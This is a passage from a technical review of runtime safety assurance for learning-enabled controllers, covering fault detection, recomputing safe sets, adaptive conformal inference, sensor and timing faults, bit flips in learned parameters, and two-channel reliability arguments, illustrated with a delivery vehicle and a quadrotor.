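The second component calculates two numbers for each answer, credibility and confidence. Credibility is high if the new data resemble the training examples of the chosen class, and confidence is high if they do not resemble those of any other class. The component combines the two numbers and rejects the answer if the result is below a threshold.

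The researchers ran 349 simulations to train and calibrate the system, then tested it on 60 missions with sharper turns. The network alone was right 84.05% of the time. They report that the system with the second component had a recall of 98.37%, an accuracy of 93.85% and a rejection rate of 12.54%. These figures are consistent if recall means the share of the network's correct answers that the second component accepted.

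On that reading, the network would give 8,405 correct answers and 1,595 wrong ones in every 10,000. The second component would accept 8,268 of the correct answers and 478 of the wrong ones. About 5.5% of the accepted answers would therefore be wrong, compared with 16% without the check. This is a substantial improvement, but much smaller than a rise from 84% to 98% might suggest.

Compensation had a clearer effect on the missions, reducing the number the vehicle failed to finish from 27 of 60 to 6 of 60. All 6 involved severe damage to a rear thruster. The controller took 2.42 seconds on average to compensate after a fault began.

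These were single faults of the kinds used in training. One weakness of the design in an unforeseen event is that the software treats the vehicle as normal when the second component rejects an answer. A fault unlike any in the training data is likely to produce such an answer, and the vehicle would then carry on as before. A safer rule would shrink the safe set after repeated rejections, since they are a sign that the model may not fit.

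### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers who have proved a system safe can also monitor the assumptions of the proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, set out how this might work for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Their proof that the vehicle neither hits an obstacle nor loses the pipe depends on six assumptions:

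- The vehicle started in one of the states that the proof covers.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts, within a stated error.
- Its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is accurate within a stated error.
- Its estimates of the distance and direction to the pipe are accurate within stated errors.
- It does not miss an obstacle.
- It does not report an obstacle that isn't there.

Which of these assumptions matter depends on whether the vehicle detects an obstacle. If it detects none, the accuracy of the obstacle's distance and the assumption about false reports are irrelevant; if it detects one, the assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant. Ruchkin and colleagues write these conditions as a logical formula so that the monitor does not lower its confidence over an irrelevant assumption.

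The monitor estimates the probability that each relevant assumption holds and combines the results. If the proof is correct and the engineers have found every assumption that could fail, the combined figure is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. A cautious engineer can calculate this bound by adding the probabilities of failure and subtracting the total from one. If each of five assumptions has at most a 1% chance of being false, there is at least a 95% chance that all five are true, however they are related. Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds would be wrong, because one cause, such as murky water, can break several assumptions together.

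The paper proposes this approach and leaves much of the implementation for later. It also acknowledges that a difficulty will remain, because the assumptions are about true quantities, such as the real distance to an obstacle, but the vehicle can check them only through its own sensors.

### Recomputing the safe set in flight

Once the software has detected a mismatch, it can try to compute a new safe set. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, did this on a quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down between a floor and a ceiling. Their model had a known part and an unknown disturbance, such as an unexpected push from the air. They bounded the disturbance at each height and speed, then used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find the safe set, which contained the states from which the quadrotor could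 avoid the floor and ceiling under the worst disturbance within the bound. A safe controller took over from the learner at the edge of this set.

They then estimated the disturbance from the residuals using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from scattered measurements and gives a margin of error for each estimate. The margin is generally wider further from the measurements. At each state, they set the new bound to the range that, according to the model, contained the disturbance with 95% probability. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound is right at every state may be much lower.

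Recomputing the safe set took about 2 seconds, during which the delivery vehicle would travel 20 metres, so Fisac and colleagues added a faster check that runs between updates. The check uses the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state is still within its bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the state is well inside the safe set.

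In one flight, the quadrotor began with a cautious bound on disturbances of 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. After 10 seconds, it computed a larger safe set from too little data, and this set was too large. The fast check soon detected disturbances close to the new bound and kept the quadrotor away from the ground, preventing a crash. A further update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a set between the first two in size, and the quadrotor resumed its planned path.

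In another experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. The quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground without the check, but with it, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. The safe set did not change in this test, so the result supports detecting a mismatch early and retreating, but not recomputing the safe set after a sudden event.

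According to the framework's theory, if the bound is right all along one closed contour between the quadrotor and the edge of the safe set, the safe controller can keep the quadrotor inside that contour, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. But checking a whole contour requires computing a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points. The experiments therefore checked the bound at the current state, which gives only a local guarantee.

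### Faster ways to update the set

Several groups have since tried to shorten the calculation. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from an existing approximate safe set and corrects it step by step. A faster version recalculates only the parts that need it. In tests, ground vehicles and quadcopters used the method to adapt during operation to new obstacles and to wind that the original model left out. The safety guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within a known bound.

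*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a solver that runs on a robot's graphics processor. The paper suggests that the solver could, for example, adjust a car's safety limits to the current grip of the road. It leaves testing with a disturbance that changes during a mission to future work.

A neural network can replace most of the calculation. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) trained one to produce a new safe set whenever the obstacles change. They then tested the set statistically to find the largest part that meets a chosen level of safety. In simulation, the whole process ran fast enough for real-time planning.

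This deals with a new arrangement of obstacles, but not with a damaged plant. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a learned safe set cannot have a stronger guarantee than the model used to train it. If a vehicle's brakes failed, a network trained only on sound brakes would still produce a safe set quickly, but that set would be for a vehicle whose brakes work.

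### Widening the set with Gaussian processes

A machine that has shrunk its safe set has to learn about states outside that set without entering dangerous ones. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) showed in simulation how to do this for a fixed controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to a controller that improves as it learns.

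Their method uses an energy-like quantity, similar to V in the proof for the leaning load. If this quantity falls at every step from every state inside one of its contours, the system stays inside the contour and settles. The software has no exact model of the plant, so it uses a Gaussian process to predict the next value with a margin of error. If the current value is 4 and the prediction is 3.6 ± 0.3, the worst case is 3.9. That is still below 4, so the state passes. With a margin of 0.5, the worst case is 4.1, and the state fails until more data narrow the margin.

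The software tests a grid of states and requires a slightly larger fall at each one to cover the states in between. It then takes measurements where uncertainty is greatest, but only where it can show that the system will stay inside the current contour. As the margins narrow, more states pass the test and the contour can grow.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the estimated region stays inside the true one throughout learning. Their proof assumes that the plant's behaviour does not jump between neighbouring states, that the margins of error are right for all states and times with that probability, and that learning starts with a controller that is safe in some small region. In a simulation, a neural network learned to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall.

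An unforeseen event can break all three assumptions. The method also handles changes in the plant poorly. Each time new data arrive, it keeps only the overlap between the old and new margins, so a state that has passed once never fails later. This is reasonable if the plant stays the same, but if the brakes weaken, the method will go on using old data to certify stops that the vehicle can no longer make.

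After an alarm, the software should discard or widen the old margins and restart from a region where the backup still works. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest treating time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements count for less. A sudden fault needs a deliberate reset, because this method would still give heavy weight to a measurement taken one second before the fault, even though it is now wrong. Zhou and colleagues add that if no available trial is safe after a change, the robot must stop exploring.

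### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), adjusts the size of a prediction range according to how often the range has been wrong. It needs no model of the plant and no assumption about how the data change. The delivery vehicle adjusted its stopping margin in much the same way, increasing it by 19 centimetres after a miss and otherwise reducing it by 1 centimetre.

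Suppose the vehicle predicts a range for its deceleration ten times a second and wants to be wrong 5% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction would make the range wide enough to cover 95% of recent errors. The adaptive version replaces the fixed 5% with a setting α(t), and a lower setting gives a wider range. After each prediction, it applies the rule

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where α is the target error rate, err(t) is 1 if the measurement fell outside the range and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the setting by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005.

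The guarantee follows from the fact that the setting cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next prediction cannot be wrong and the setting rises. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty, so the next prediction must be wrong and the setting falls. As no step is larger than γ, the setting always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If there are E errors in T steps, adding up the adjustments gives

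α(T+1) = α₁ + γ(αT − E),

where α₁ is the starting value. Rearranging this and using the limits on α(T+1) gives

|E/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With the target and the starting value both 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 96/T. The error rate is therefore within 0.096 of the target after 1,000 steps (100 seconds for the vehicle) and within 0.0096 after 10,000 steps (about 17 minutes). *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

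The formula gives both an upper and a lower limit on the number of errors. Only the upper limit matters for a safety argument, and the same equation gives a tighter one. Since α(T+1) cannot fall below −0.01, E can be at most 0.05T + 6, which is 56 errors in 1,000 steps.

Even this limit allows the six extra errors to occur in a row immediately after a failure. They would take 0.6 seconds, and the vehicle would travel 6 metres in that time. The setting would then be below 0, and the range would include no braking at all.

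The first seconds after a failure can also be much worse than this. During a long period with few errors, the setting might have risen to 0.30, which makes the range narrow. The system could then make as many as 32 errors in a row, over about 3 seconds, and the long-run average would still be correct.

A larger γ shortens the run of errors. With γ = 0.05 and a setting of 0.05, at most two errors can occur in a row. But the range then swings between very wide and very narrow. Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. They tested the method on daily share prices with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate of the adaptive ranges stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while non-adaptive ranges missed it by a wide margin for some shares. Gibbs and Candès calculated these error rates as averages over 500 trading days, a period better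 suited to investing than to controlling a vehicle with failing brakes.

### Weighting errors by the harm they do

The ordinary rule makes the same adjustment after a near miss as after a serious violation. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* replaces the error term err(t) with err(t) × (1 + βc), where c is the severity of the violation, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst, and β sets its weight. With β = 9, the worst violation counts as ten ordinary errors. In the long run, the system violates its limits on at most a fraction α of steps, and the average severity over all steps is at most α/β.

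The paper compares the two rules on four simulated control problems in which the controller can perform better by leaving the permitted region. In one problem, a car on a hill, the target rate was 10%. The cost-aware rule broke the limit on 1.53% of steps and the ordinary rule on 5.98%. The cost-aware rule also reduced the average severity by nearly four-fifths, with slightly worse performance. In another problem, the plant's behaviour changed during the run, and both controllers left the permitted region. The cost-aware controller recovered after one violation, while the ordinary one had ten over the same period.

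The improvement therefore comes mainly after the first violation. The proofs also assume that the controller can always find an action that satisfies its current safety constraint. The paper suggests using a recovery manoeuvre, such as emergency braking or hovering, as that action, but the unforeseen event may have disabled the manoeuvre too.

### Undetected events and empty safe sets

Some events mislead the detector as well as the controller. A faulty sensor can make a residual disappear. A classifier that covers only single faults might mistake two weak thrusters for one badly damaged thruster, and the controller would then compensate for the wrong problem. If engineers recalibrate a novelty detector every week on the latest data, it may come to classify slowly failing brakes as normal.

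If an event goes undetected, the machine is protected only by the safety margin its designers included. *ConDR* (2026) tests such margins in a simulated chase, where a safety filter helps one vehicle avoid another. The experimenters made the pursuer faster and the other vehicle slower by the same percentage, without updating the filter's model. Each filter's collision rate stayed roughly constant until the mismatch was about as large as its margin, then rose. A filter with no margin began to fail at a very small mismatch. Larger margins also made the computed safe set match the true one less closely, so designers cannot just choose a huge margin.

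The system may also detect an event when no safe action is left. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second with a 22-metre gap when its maximum braking deceleration falls to 1 metre per second squared. With the usual 0.2-second delay before braking, it now needs 52 metres to stop. Shrinking the safe set correctly places the vehicle outside it, but even full braking after the delay would reduce the impact speed only to about 7.7 metres per second.

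An algorithm that is guaranteed to find a safe set can still return an empty one. Tonkens and colleagues note that the empty set meets the mathematical definition of a safe set, since it contains no state from which the system could leave. Engineers should check for this result and decide in advance what the machine will do if it occurs.

The system can keep using the safe controller of Fisac and colleagues, which always chooses the command with the best outcome under the worst disturbance in its model. The controller still produces a command when the system is outside the safe set, but nobody can then guarantee that the command will prevent harm. For the delivery vehicle, the command would be full braking, or steering into an empty space if the model includes steering. An aircraft has to keep flying, so unlike a ground robot, it cannot stop exploring. Every command it sends after the damage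 also tests how it now responds, and its designers can at least make it try small commands first if it is high enough to do so.

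## Allowing for faulty hardware, faulty software and late computation

The delivery vehicle's guard brakes when the gap ahead shrinks to 12 metres, which leaves just enough room to stop. This works only if the guard has the correct speed for the vehicle, finishes its calculations on time, keeps the right numbers in memory and contains no software defects. If one of these assumptions fails, the vehicle can hit a lorry even if its brakes work.

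Learning adds two problems. A momentary fault can alter the system's learned parameters, with effects that last after the fault ends. The system can also treat errors from a faulty sensor as a change in the world.

### Wrong measurements

Suppose the speed sensor reads 20% low while a separate laser scanner measures the gap correctly. At a true speed of 10 metres per second, the sensor reads 8, so the guard calculates that the vehicle needs 8 metres to stop. The guard brakes 4 metres too late, and the vehicle hits the lorry at 6.3 metres per second.

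With a second speed sensor, the guard could detect a disagreement but not tell which sensor is wrong. With a third, it can trust the two that agree, as long as no more than one is faulty. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. If any q measurements may be wrong in any way, the guard can keep its guarantee only if the safety-relevant quantity could still be worked out after removing any 2q measurements. Tolerating one faulty speed sensor therefore requires at least three sensors. Without measurement noise, the condition is also sufficient.

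The guard only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the plant is on, which can make the condition easier to meet than if it had to determine the plant's full state. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile phone network, a guard that had to determine the full state could tolerate one corrupted measurement, one that only had to detect an outage in one cell could tolerate two, and one that only had to monitor the total load could tolerate three. Adding three measurements that outsiders cannot influence raised the tolerable number from two to six. However, an error of a fraction of a per cent in the model could change the tolerable number by a factor of three, so engineers should not rely on a design that only just meets the condition.

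If the condition does not hold, the guard can check every state that fits the measurements and intervene if any of them is dangerous. With two speed sensors reading 8 and 10, it would use 10. This guard does not miss a danger, but it sometimes brakes when there is none. Comparing measurements over time also adds delay. If the guard needs five readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, its estimate is of the vehicle's state 0.4 seconds earlier, so at 10 metres per second the vehicle must keep a gap 4 metres longer.

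When errors are random and their frequency has been measured, engineers can instead calculate a probability of failure. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives such a calculation for a guard that computes a set of permitted commands from uncertain measurements. The calculation counts an error whenever the set contains any unsafe command, because the learner might choose that one. The resulting bound therefore holds for any learner.

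A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour. To keep the chance of any error in that hour below one in 1,000, each check may be wrong at most about once in 36 million times. Engineers must then add the remaining risk that the backup's safety argument is wrong.

### When a learner believes a faulty sensor

If the vehicle commands a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and measures 4, its brakes may have lost 20% of their force, or its speed sensor may be reading 20% low. A learner that can adjust only its estimate of the brakes will lower that estimate even when the sensor is at fault.

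If the sensor is at fault, this makes the guard brake earlier, but not early enough. With a speed reading of 8 and an estimated deceleration of 4, the guard calculates a stopping distance of 9.6 metres, but the vehicle needs 12, so it would hit the lorry at 4.9 metres per second.

A sensor that reads high can do harm even after it recovers. If it reads 25% high for a few minutes, the learner records a deceleration of 6.25 metres per second squared and overestimates the strength of the brakes. That estimate remains after the sensor returns to normal. If the guard uses it, the vehicle will brake at 10 metres instead of 12 and hit the lorry at 4.5 metres per second, even though the sensor and brakes are both working properly. Letting the learner lengthen the gap but never shorten it prevents this accident, though not the one with the low reading.

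An accelerometer can help distinguish weak brakes from a faulty speed sensor because it measures deceleration independently of the wheels. If both instruments measure 4 on a level road, the brakes are probably weak. If the accelerometer measures 5 instead, the speed sensor is probably wrong. The vehicle should stop learning as soon as the two measurements differ, and discard whatever it has learned since they last matched.

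### Missed deadlines

The guard's computer may also produce the right answer too late. If the guard runs every 100 milliseconds and misses one cycle, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels another metre before it brakes.

| Cycles missed in a row | Gap needed at 10 m/s (m) | Impact speed if the guard should have acted at 12 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No impact |
| 1 | 13 | 3.2 |
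| 2 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 17 | 7.1 |

Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* why such delays are hard to rule out. On a modern processor, the same program usually finishes quickly but occasionally takes far longer, so its longest possible running time is hard to determine. Designing for a pessimistic estimate of that time leaves most of the processor's capacity unused. A learner that shares the computer can add to the delay, since an unforeseen event may trigger retraining just when the guard needs to respond.

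Xu and colleagues therefore allow some missed deadlines and calculate how far these misses can move the system from its intended path. The engineer first specifies which patterns of misses are allowed, for example no more than one miss in a row, or at least two on-time cycles in every three. The deviation is the greatest distance, over a fixed period, between the path with misses and the path without any. The system counts as safe if no allowed pattern can make the deviation exceed a stated limit.

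There are too many patterns to check individually, since 150 cycles allow 2¹⁵⁰ sequences of hits and misses before any limit applies. In the most precise of their three methods, Xu and colleagues follow every permitted pattern for a short stretch, such as 16 cycles. They then draw an envelope around the resulting states and start the next stretch from it. They keep separate envelopes for different numbers of recent misses, because these determine which sequences may come next. The envelopes include some states the system can never reach, so the result is an upper bound on the deviation rather than its exact maximum.

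In one example, they applied this method to a model of a small racing car whose steering controller runs every 20 milliseconds. The limit on the deviation was 0.01. With no more than one missed deadline in a row, the calculated upper bound on the deviation was 0.0070, so the car was safe. With up to two in a row, the bound was 0.0169 and the proof failed, although the true deviation may be smaller. The controller was stable in both cases, so an engineer who checked only stability would have accepted both.

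The same calculation can help schedule several controllers on one processor. Xu and colleagues find the patterns of misses that each controller can tolerate, then search for a schedule that keeps every controller within its own patterns. They tested this with five controllers, including cruise control and suspension. With 15-millisecond cycles, only one task fitted into each cycle and no safe schedule existed. With 28-millisecond cycles, they found a safe schedule without changing the controllers, but with 40-millisecond cycles they had to redesign the controllers. Some safe schedules existed even though the processor could not have run every task on time. On the delivery vehicle, a sensible schedule would run the guard in every cycle and allow only the learner to miss cycles.

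Engineers also have to decide which command to send when a controller is late. Xu and colleagues found that, for the racing car, repeating the last command and abandoning the late calculation gave the smallest deviation in every case they compared. But this is a bad rule for a guard, because its last output may have been permission to keep driving. A separate timer that applies the brakes when the guard stops responding would be safer, though it would cause some unnecessary stops.

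These methods work only for linear models, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. Xu and colleagues leave combinations of late computation and wrong measurements for future work. The acceptable deviation also depends on the surroundings, since an extra metre that is harmless in an empty yard causes a collision behind a parked lorry.

### Recomputing before a safety result expires

Some calculations take much longer than one cycle. For example, the quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues took 2 seconds to compute a new safe set. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* gives a rule for starting such a calculation early enough, by converting the remaining safety margin into time.

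Let h be the margin, such as the number of metres left before the guard must brake. If h never shrinks faster than a known rate α(h), the time left is at least

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from s = 0 to s = h.

The delivery vehicle must brake at 12 metres and closes the gap at no more than 10 metres per second, so a gap of 20 metres leaves at least Φ = (20 − 12)/10 = 0.8 seconds before it must brake. If a new calculation takes at most L seconds and the software checks Φ every Δt seconds, it starts the calculation when Φ falls to L + 2Δt. If Φ falls to Δt before the result is ready, the software switches to the backup. With L = 2 and Δt = 0.1, it must start the calculation when Φ is 2.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 34 metres.

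The paper includes a proof that this rule keeps the system safe, and a simulation of one car following another. The rule caused no violations of the safety limit with calculation times of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds. Two simpler schedulers, which waited for the distance to reach a threshold, violated the limit every time. Checking the time left took 2 microseconds, compared with 121 for a method that simulated the cars' motion at every check. However, the simulation tested the rule only lightly, because the rule never had to start a new calculation at 10 and 50 milliseconds and started only three at 100 milliseconds.

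The proof requires a true upper limit on the calculation time, a backup that takes over instantly, and a margin that shrinks no faster than assumed. An unforeseen event can make the margin shrink faster. If the lorry starts to reverse towards the vehicle at 2 metres per second, the 0.8 seconds fall to 0.67.

### Bit errors that a learner keeps

A bit stored in a computer can flip without permanent damage to the hardware. *PHOENIX* (2026) lists causes such as cosmic radiation, ever smaller transistors and low operating voltages. A flipped bit may have no effect, crash the program or silently corrupt its data. Silent corruption is the most dangerous for a guard, because a separate timer can at least detect a crash.

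The harm depends on which bit flips. Suppose the controller for the leaning load has correctly estimated θ̂ = 3 and stores it in the common 32-bit floating-point format. Flipping the least significant bit changes the estimate by less than a millionth. Flipping one of the eight bits that set the number's scale can turn 3 into 48. The total gain is then 49, well above the value of about 29 at which the suspension becomes unstable. The learning rule can only raise the estimate, so it cannot correct the error, and the load's swaying will raise the estimate further.

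A corrupted gain would make a frozen controller just as unstable, but its computer could compare the gain with a protected copy and restore it. A learner's parameters are supposed to change, so an original copy cannot be used to check their current values. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped bits, protects a parameter after the learner has written it, but does not help if the processor miscalculated the value before storing it.

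*Repair Brain Damage* (2026), on error correction for neural networks, separates these two kinds of error. If a layer of a network multiplies its input x by weights H, then memory errors E and calculation errors e change its output to

y = (H + E)x + e.

In a frozen network, a momentary calculation error affects only one output. If the network is learning, the same error can enter the next weight update, after which it becomes part of E and affects every later output.

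The projection described earlier, which keeps θ̂ between 0 and 5, also limits this damage. If the computer applies the limit every time it reads the estimate, 48 becomes 5 and the total gain is only 6. But a range check misses errors that stay within the range. For example, flipping a different bit turns 3 into almost zero. If learning is slow, a load already leaning by 1 degree would then topple before the controller relearned the value, as in the earlier example.

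### Experiments that inject faults into learners

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) flipped bits in navigation software while it was still learning. In their simpler task, an agent learned by trial and error to cross a grid without falling into traps. The agent stored what it had learned as 8-bit numbers, in either a table or a neural network. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

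A few flipped bits early in training did little harm, and occasionally helped by making the agent try new routes. Many flipped bits late in training did the most damage. The neural network usually recovered after more training, while the table took about twice as long and sometimes had not recovered when training ended.

Permanent faults that left up to 0.7% of the bits in the network's memory stuck at 0 made almost no difference, but as few as 0.2% stuck at 1 ruined the training. The network's weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so bits stuck at 1 changed more of the stored values and often made them much larger. Above a certain number of stuck bits, another 1,000 rounds of training brought no clear improvement.

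Wan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a more realistic simulation, in which a drone learned to avoid obstacles. They trained its network in advance and let the last two layers keep learning in flight. The drone flew a shorter distance before crashing when faults occurred later or flipped more bits, and a much shorter distance when one bit in 1,000 was stuck at 1.

One remedy was to have the agent on the grid explore more whenever its score dropped by more than 25% within 50 rounds. This made almost all momentary faults in the first 800 rounds harmless, but reduced the harm from permanent faults by only about 10%. Exploring also means trying actions with uncertain results, which is acceptable in a simulated grid but dangerous in a moving vehicle without a guard. In addition, the agent cannot tell from a falling score whether the memory or the world has changed.

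The most recent experiments, in *RobustNCL* (Putra, Zhou and Shafique, 2026), tested networks that learn a series of image-recognition tasks. In one test, a network learned to distinguish five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. The researchers flipped bits in its memory before the second task and again after each new task. With one flipped bit in 200 million, the network averaged 99.84% accuracy over the five tasks. With one in 10 million, or about 215 bits in the modelled 2-gigabit memory chip, its accuracy fell to 76.38%. With one in 2 million, the network was close to guessing.

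This network used a separate group of weights for each task, and some faults occurred in groups that had not yet been trained. Putra and colleagues found that these faults gave later tasks a bad starting point and made them harder to learn. A second network, which kept being trained on old examples, tolerated far more faults and was still 98.61% accurate when one bit in 100,000 was flipped.

They then added a range check, which recorded the smallest and largest weight in each part of the network after each round of learning and replaced any weight that later fell outside that range. With one bit in 10 million flipped, accuracy returned to 99.66%, and the check increased running time by at most 2.3%. The recorded limits need protection too, so the design keeps them in radiation-hardened memory.

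These results are encouraging for image recognition, where a slightly wrong weight rarely matters. They are less informative about controllers, which can fail because of a wrong value that is still within the normal range. The experiments also used a set number of flipped bits and did not measure how often bits flip in service, so an engineer cannot convert the results into failures per hour.

In a fleet that pools what its vehicles learn, a fault in one vehicle can affect the others. *FRL-FI* (2022) studies navigation systems of this kind, with faults in the vehicles, the central server and the messages between them. Suppose 100 vehicles each send the server an estimate of 3 to be averaged. If a flipped bit in one vehicle changes its estimate to 5 × 10¹⁹, the average becomes about 5 × 10¹⁷. The server should therefore check each value before averaging, and each vehicle should check what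 it receives.

### Software defects in the guard

Even on perfect hardware, the guard's software may contain a mistake. If the learner and the guard each fail once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. They may not be, since a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, point out that using two different designs can make a system more dependable without making its dependability any easier to assess.

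Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for systems in which one channel is simple enough that it might have no defects at all. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can make the system safe. An accident requires both to fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

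P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_np,

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_np is the probability that B is not perfect. Multiplying is valid here because whether B has a defect does not depend on which demand A happens to face. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most one in 100,000.

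This assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities, but in practice the assessor only has beliefs about them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue earlier work on these difficulties in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Doubts about the two channels may be related, for example because both teams worked from the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby show how to get a conservative bound from three estimates. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a misunderstood requirement defeats both channels. The bound then rises from one in 100,000 to about 101 in 100,000, and the possible misunderstanding accounts for almost all of that total.

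When A is a learner that keeps changing, its past failure rate does not carry over to the next version. If the engineer assumes nothing about the learner, p_A is 1 and the bound is p_np. The claim then depends entirely on the guard, and in the example the bound rises to one in 100.

That 1% is the assessor's doubt about the design, not the share of guards that fail. If 1,000 vehicles run the same guard, either all of them have the defect or none do. Extra copies of the same program therefore protect against broken hardware but not against a programmer's mistake.

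Burns and Littlewood (2010) apply the same reasoning to deadlines. One channel is highly reliable. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, supports the claim that the other channel never misses a deadline. On the delivery vehicle, the second channel could be a short program whose only task is to apply the brakes when the gap falls below a fixed minimum.

A guard can also brake when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to these unnecessary interventions, which matter because the guard can cause one by itself, even when the learner works correctly. The system misses a danger only if both channels fail.

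### How often the learner calls the guard

Engineers can also work out the crash rate per hour mentioned earlier by multiplying the number of calls per hour by the guard's probability of failure per call. Suppose the guard fails once in 10,000 calls. If the learner causes a dangerous situation, and so calls the guard, once in 100 hours, the crash rate is 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the learner changes and calls the guard 10 times an hour, the crash rate rises a thousandfold to 10⁻³ per hour, even though the guard has not changed.

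To get back to 10⁻⁶ at that rate of calls, the guard could fail at most once in 10 million calls. Showing this by testing would take about 30 million calls without a failure.

The hours after an unforeseen event can account for most of the accidents. Suppose the vehicle has a serious brake fault once in 10,000 hours, and the learner then calls the guard 100 times in the hour it takes to adjust. Averaged over all driving, this adds 0.01 calls per hour, the same rate as in normal use. But if the weak brakes make the guard fail once in 100 calls, these calls cause 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, 100 times as many as normal driving does. An engineer who measured the guard's performance only before the fault would miss nearly all the risk.

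The vehicle can enforce a limit on calls to the guard by counting them. For example, after the third call in 100 hours, it could switch the learner off and drive slowly to the depot on a fixed controller. The number of calls then stays within the limit however badly the learner behaves, provided that the fixed controller itself seldom needs the guard. The failure rate of one in 10,000 must still hold for the hardest calls.

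### Shared causes and separate hardware

All these calculations no longer hold if one fault can disable both the learner and the guard. If both run on the same computer, a crash stops both, and a round of learning can take processing time that the guard needs. If they share a speed sensor, one falsely low reading gives both the wrong speed. If they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours while the vehicle is moving, improving the software cannot bring the accident rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour unless the vehicle can lose power safely. Brakes that a spring applies when the power fails would make this possible.

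The guard should therefore have its own processor, memory, clock and power supply, and at least one sensor that the learner does not use. The learner should not be able to write to the guard's memory. With this separation, the learner's computer can be cheaper and less reliable, like the non-redundant computer on NASA's NF-15B, because the safety claim holds whatever command the learner's computer sends, and even if it sends none.

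Two channels on separate computers still act through the same brakes and may rely on the same requirements and the same model of the vehicle. Engineers can list the remaining causes that could make both channels fail and estimate a rate for each, but the list cannot include unforeseen events. A second means of stopping, such as braking with the motor, covers more of these cases than a second computer does.

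### Restarting a computer on a moving vehicle

Restarting a computer clears most momentary faults, because it reloads the software from storage and discards the contents of working memory. Regular restarts also limit how long an undetected error can last. Suppose an error enters the guard's memory once in 100,000 hours on average. If each error lasts 1,000 hours, the guard is corrupted 1% of the time. If the guard restarts every hour, an error lasts half an hour on average, and the guard is corrupted 0.0005% of the time.

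But the guard gives no protection while it restarts. If a restart takes half a second, the vehicle can travel 5 metres in that time, so the guard should restart on the move only when the gap is at least 17 metres. This is the same time test used for recomputing safety results, with the restart time in place of the calculation time. If there is not enough time, a separate timer has to stop the vehicle first. It is simplest to restart the guard whenever the vehicle is parked.

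An aircraft cannot stop, so a second channel has to fly it while the first restarts. If both channels restart at once, perhaps because the same input crashed both, nothing controls the aircraft. Restarting does not remove a software defect, so the computer will crash again if the input that triggered the crash is still present. Engineers should limit the number of restart attempts and decide what the vehicle does after the last one.

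For a learner, designers must also decide which parameters to load after a restart. Loading the latest ones may restore the error that the restart was meant to clear, while loading the factory version loses the information that the brakes are weak and returns the vehicle to the old, shorter gap. A safer design reloads the factory version of the learner but keeps the guard's current safety limits in protected memory, and lets a restart tighten those limits but never relax them. After a false alarm, the vehicle may then drive more slowly than necessary until a technician or a successful brake test clears the stored warning.

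## Accepting learned changes and keeping the assurance case current

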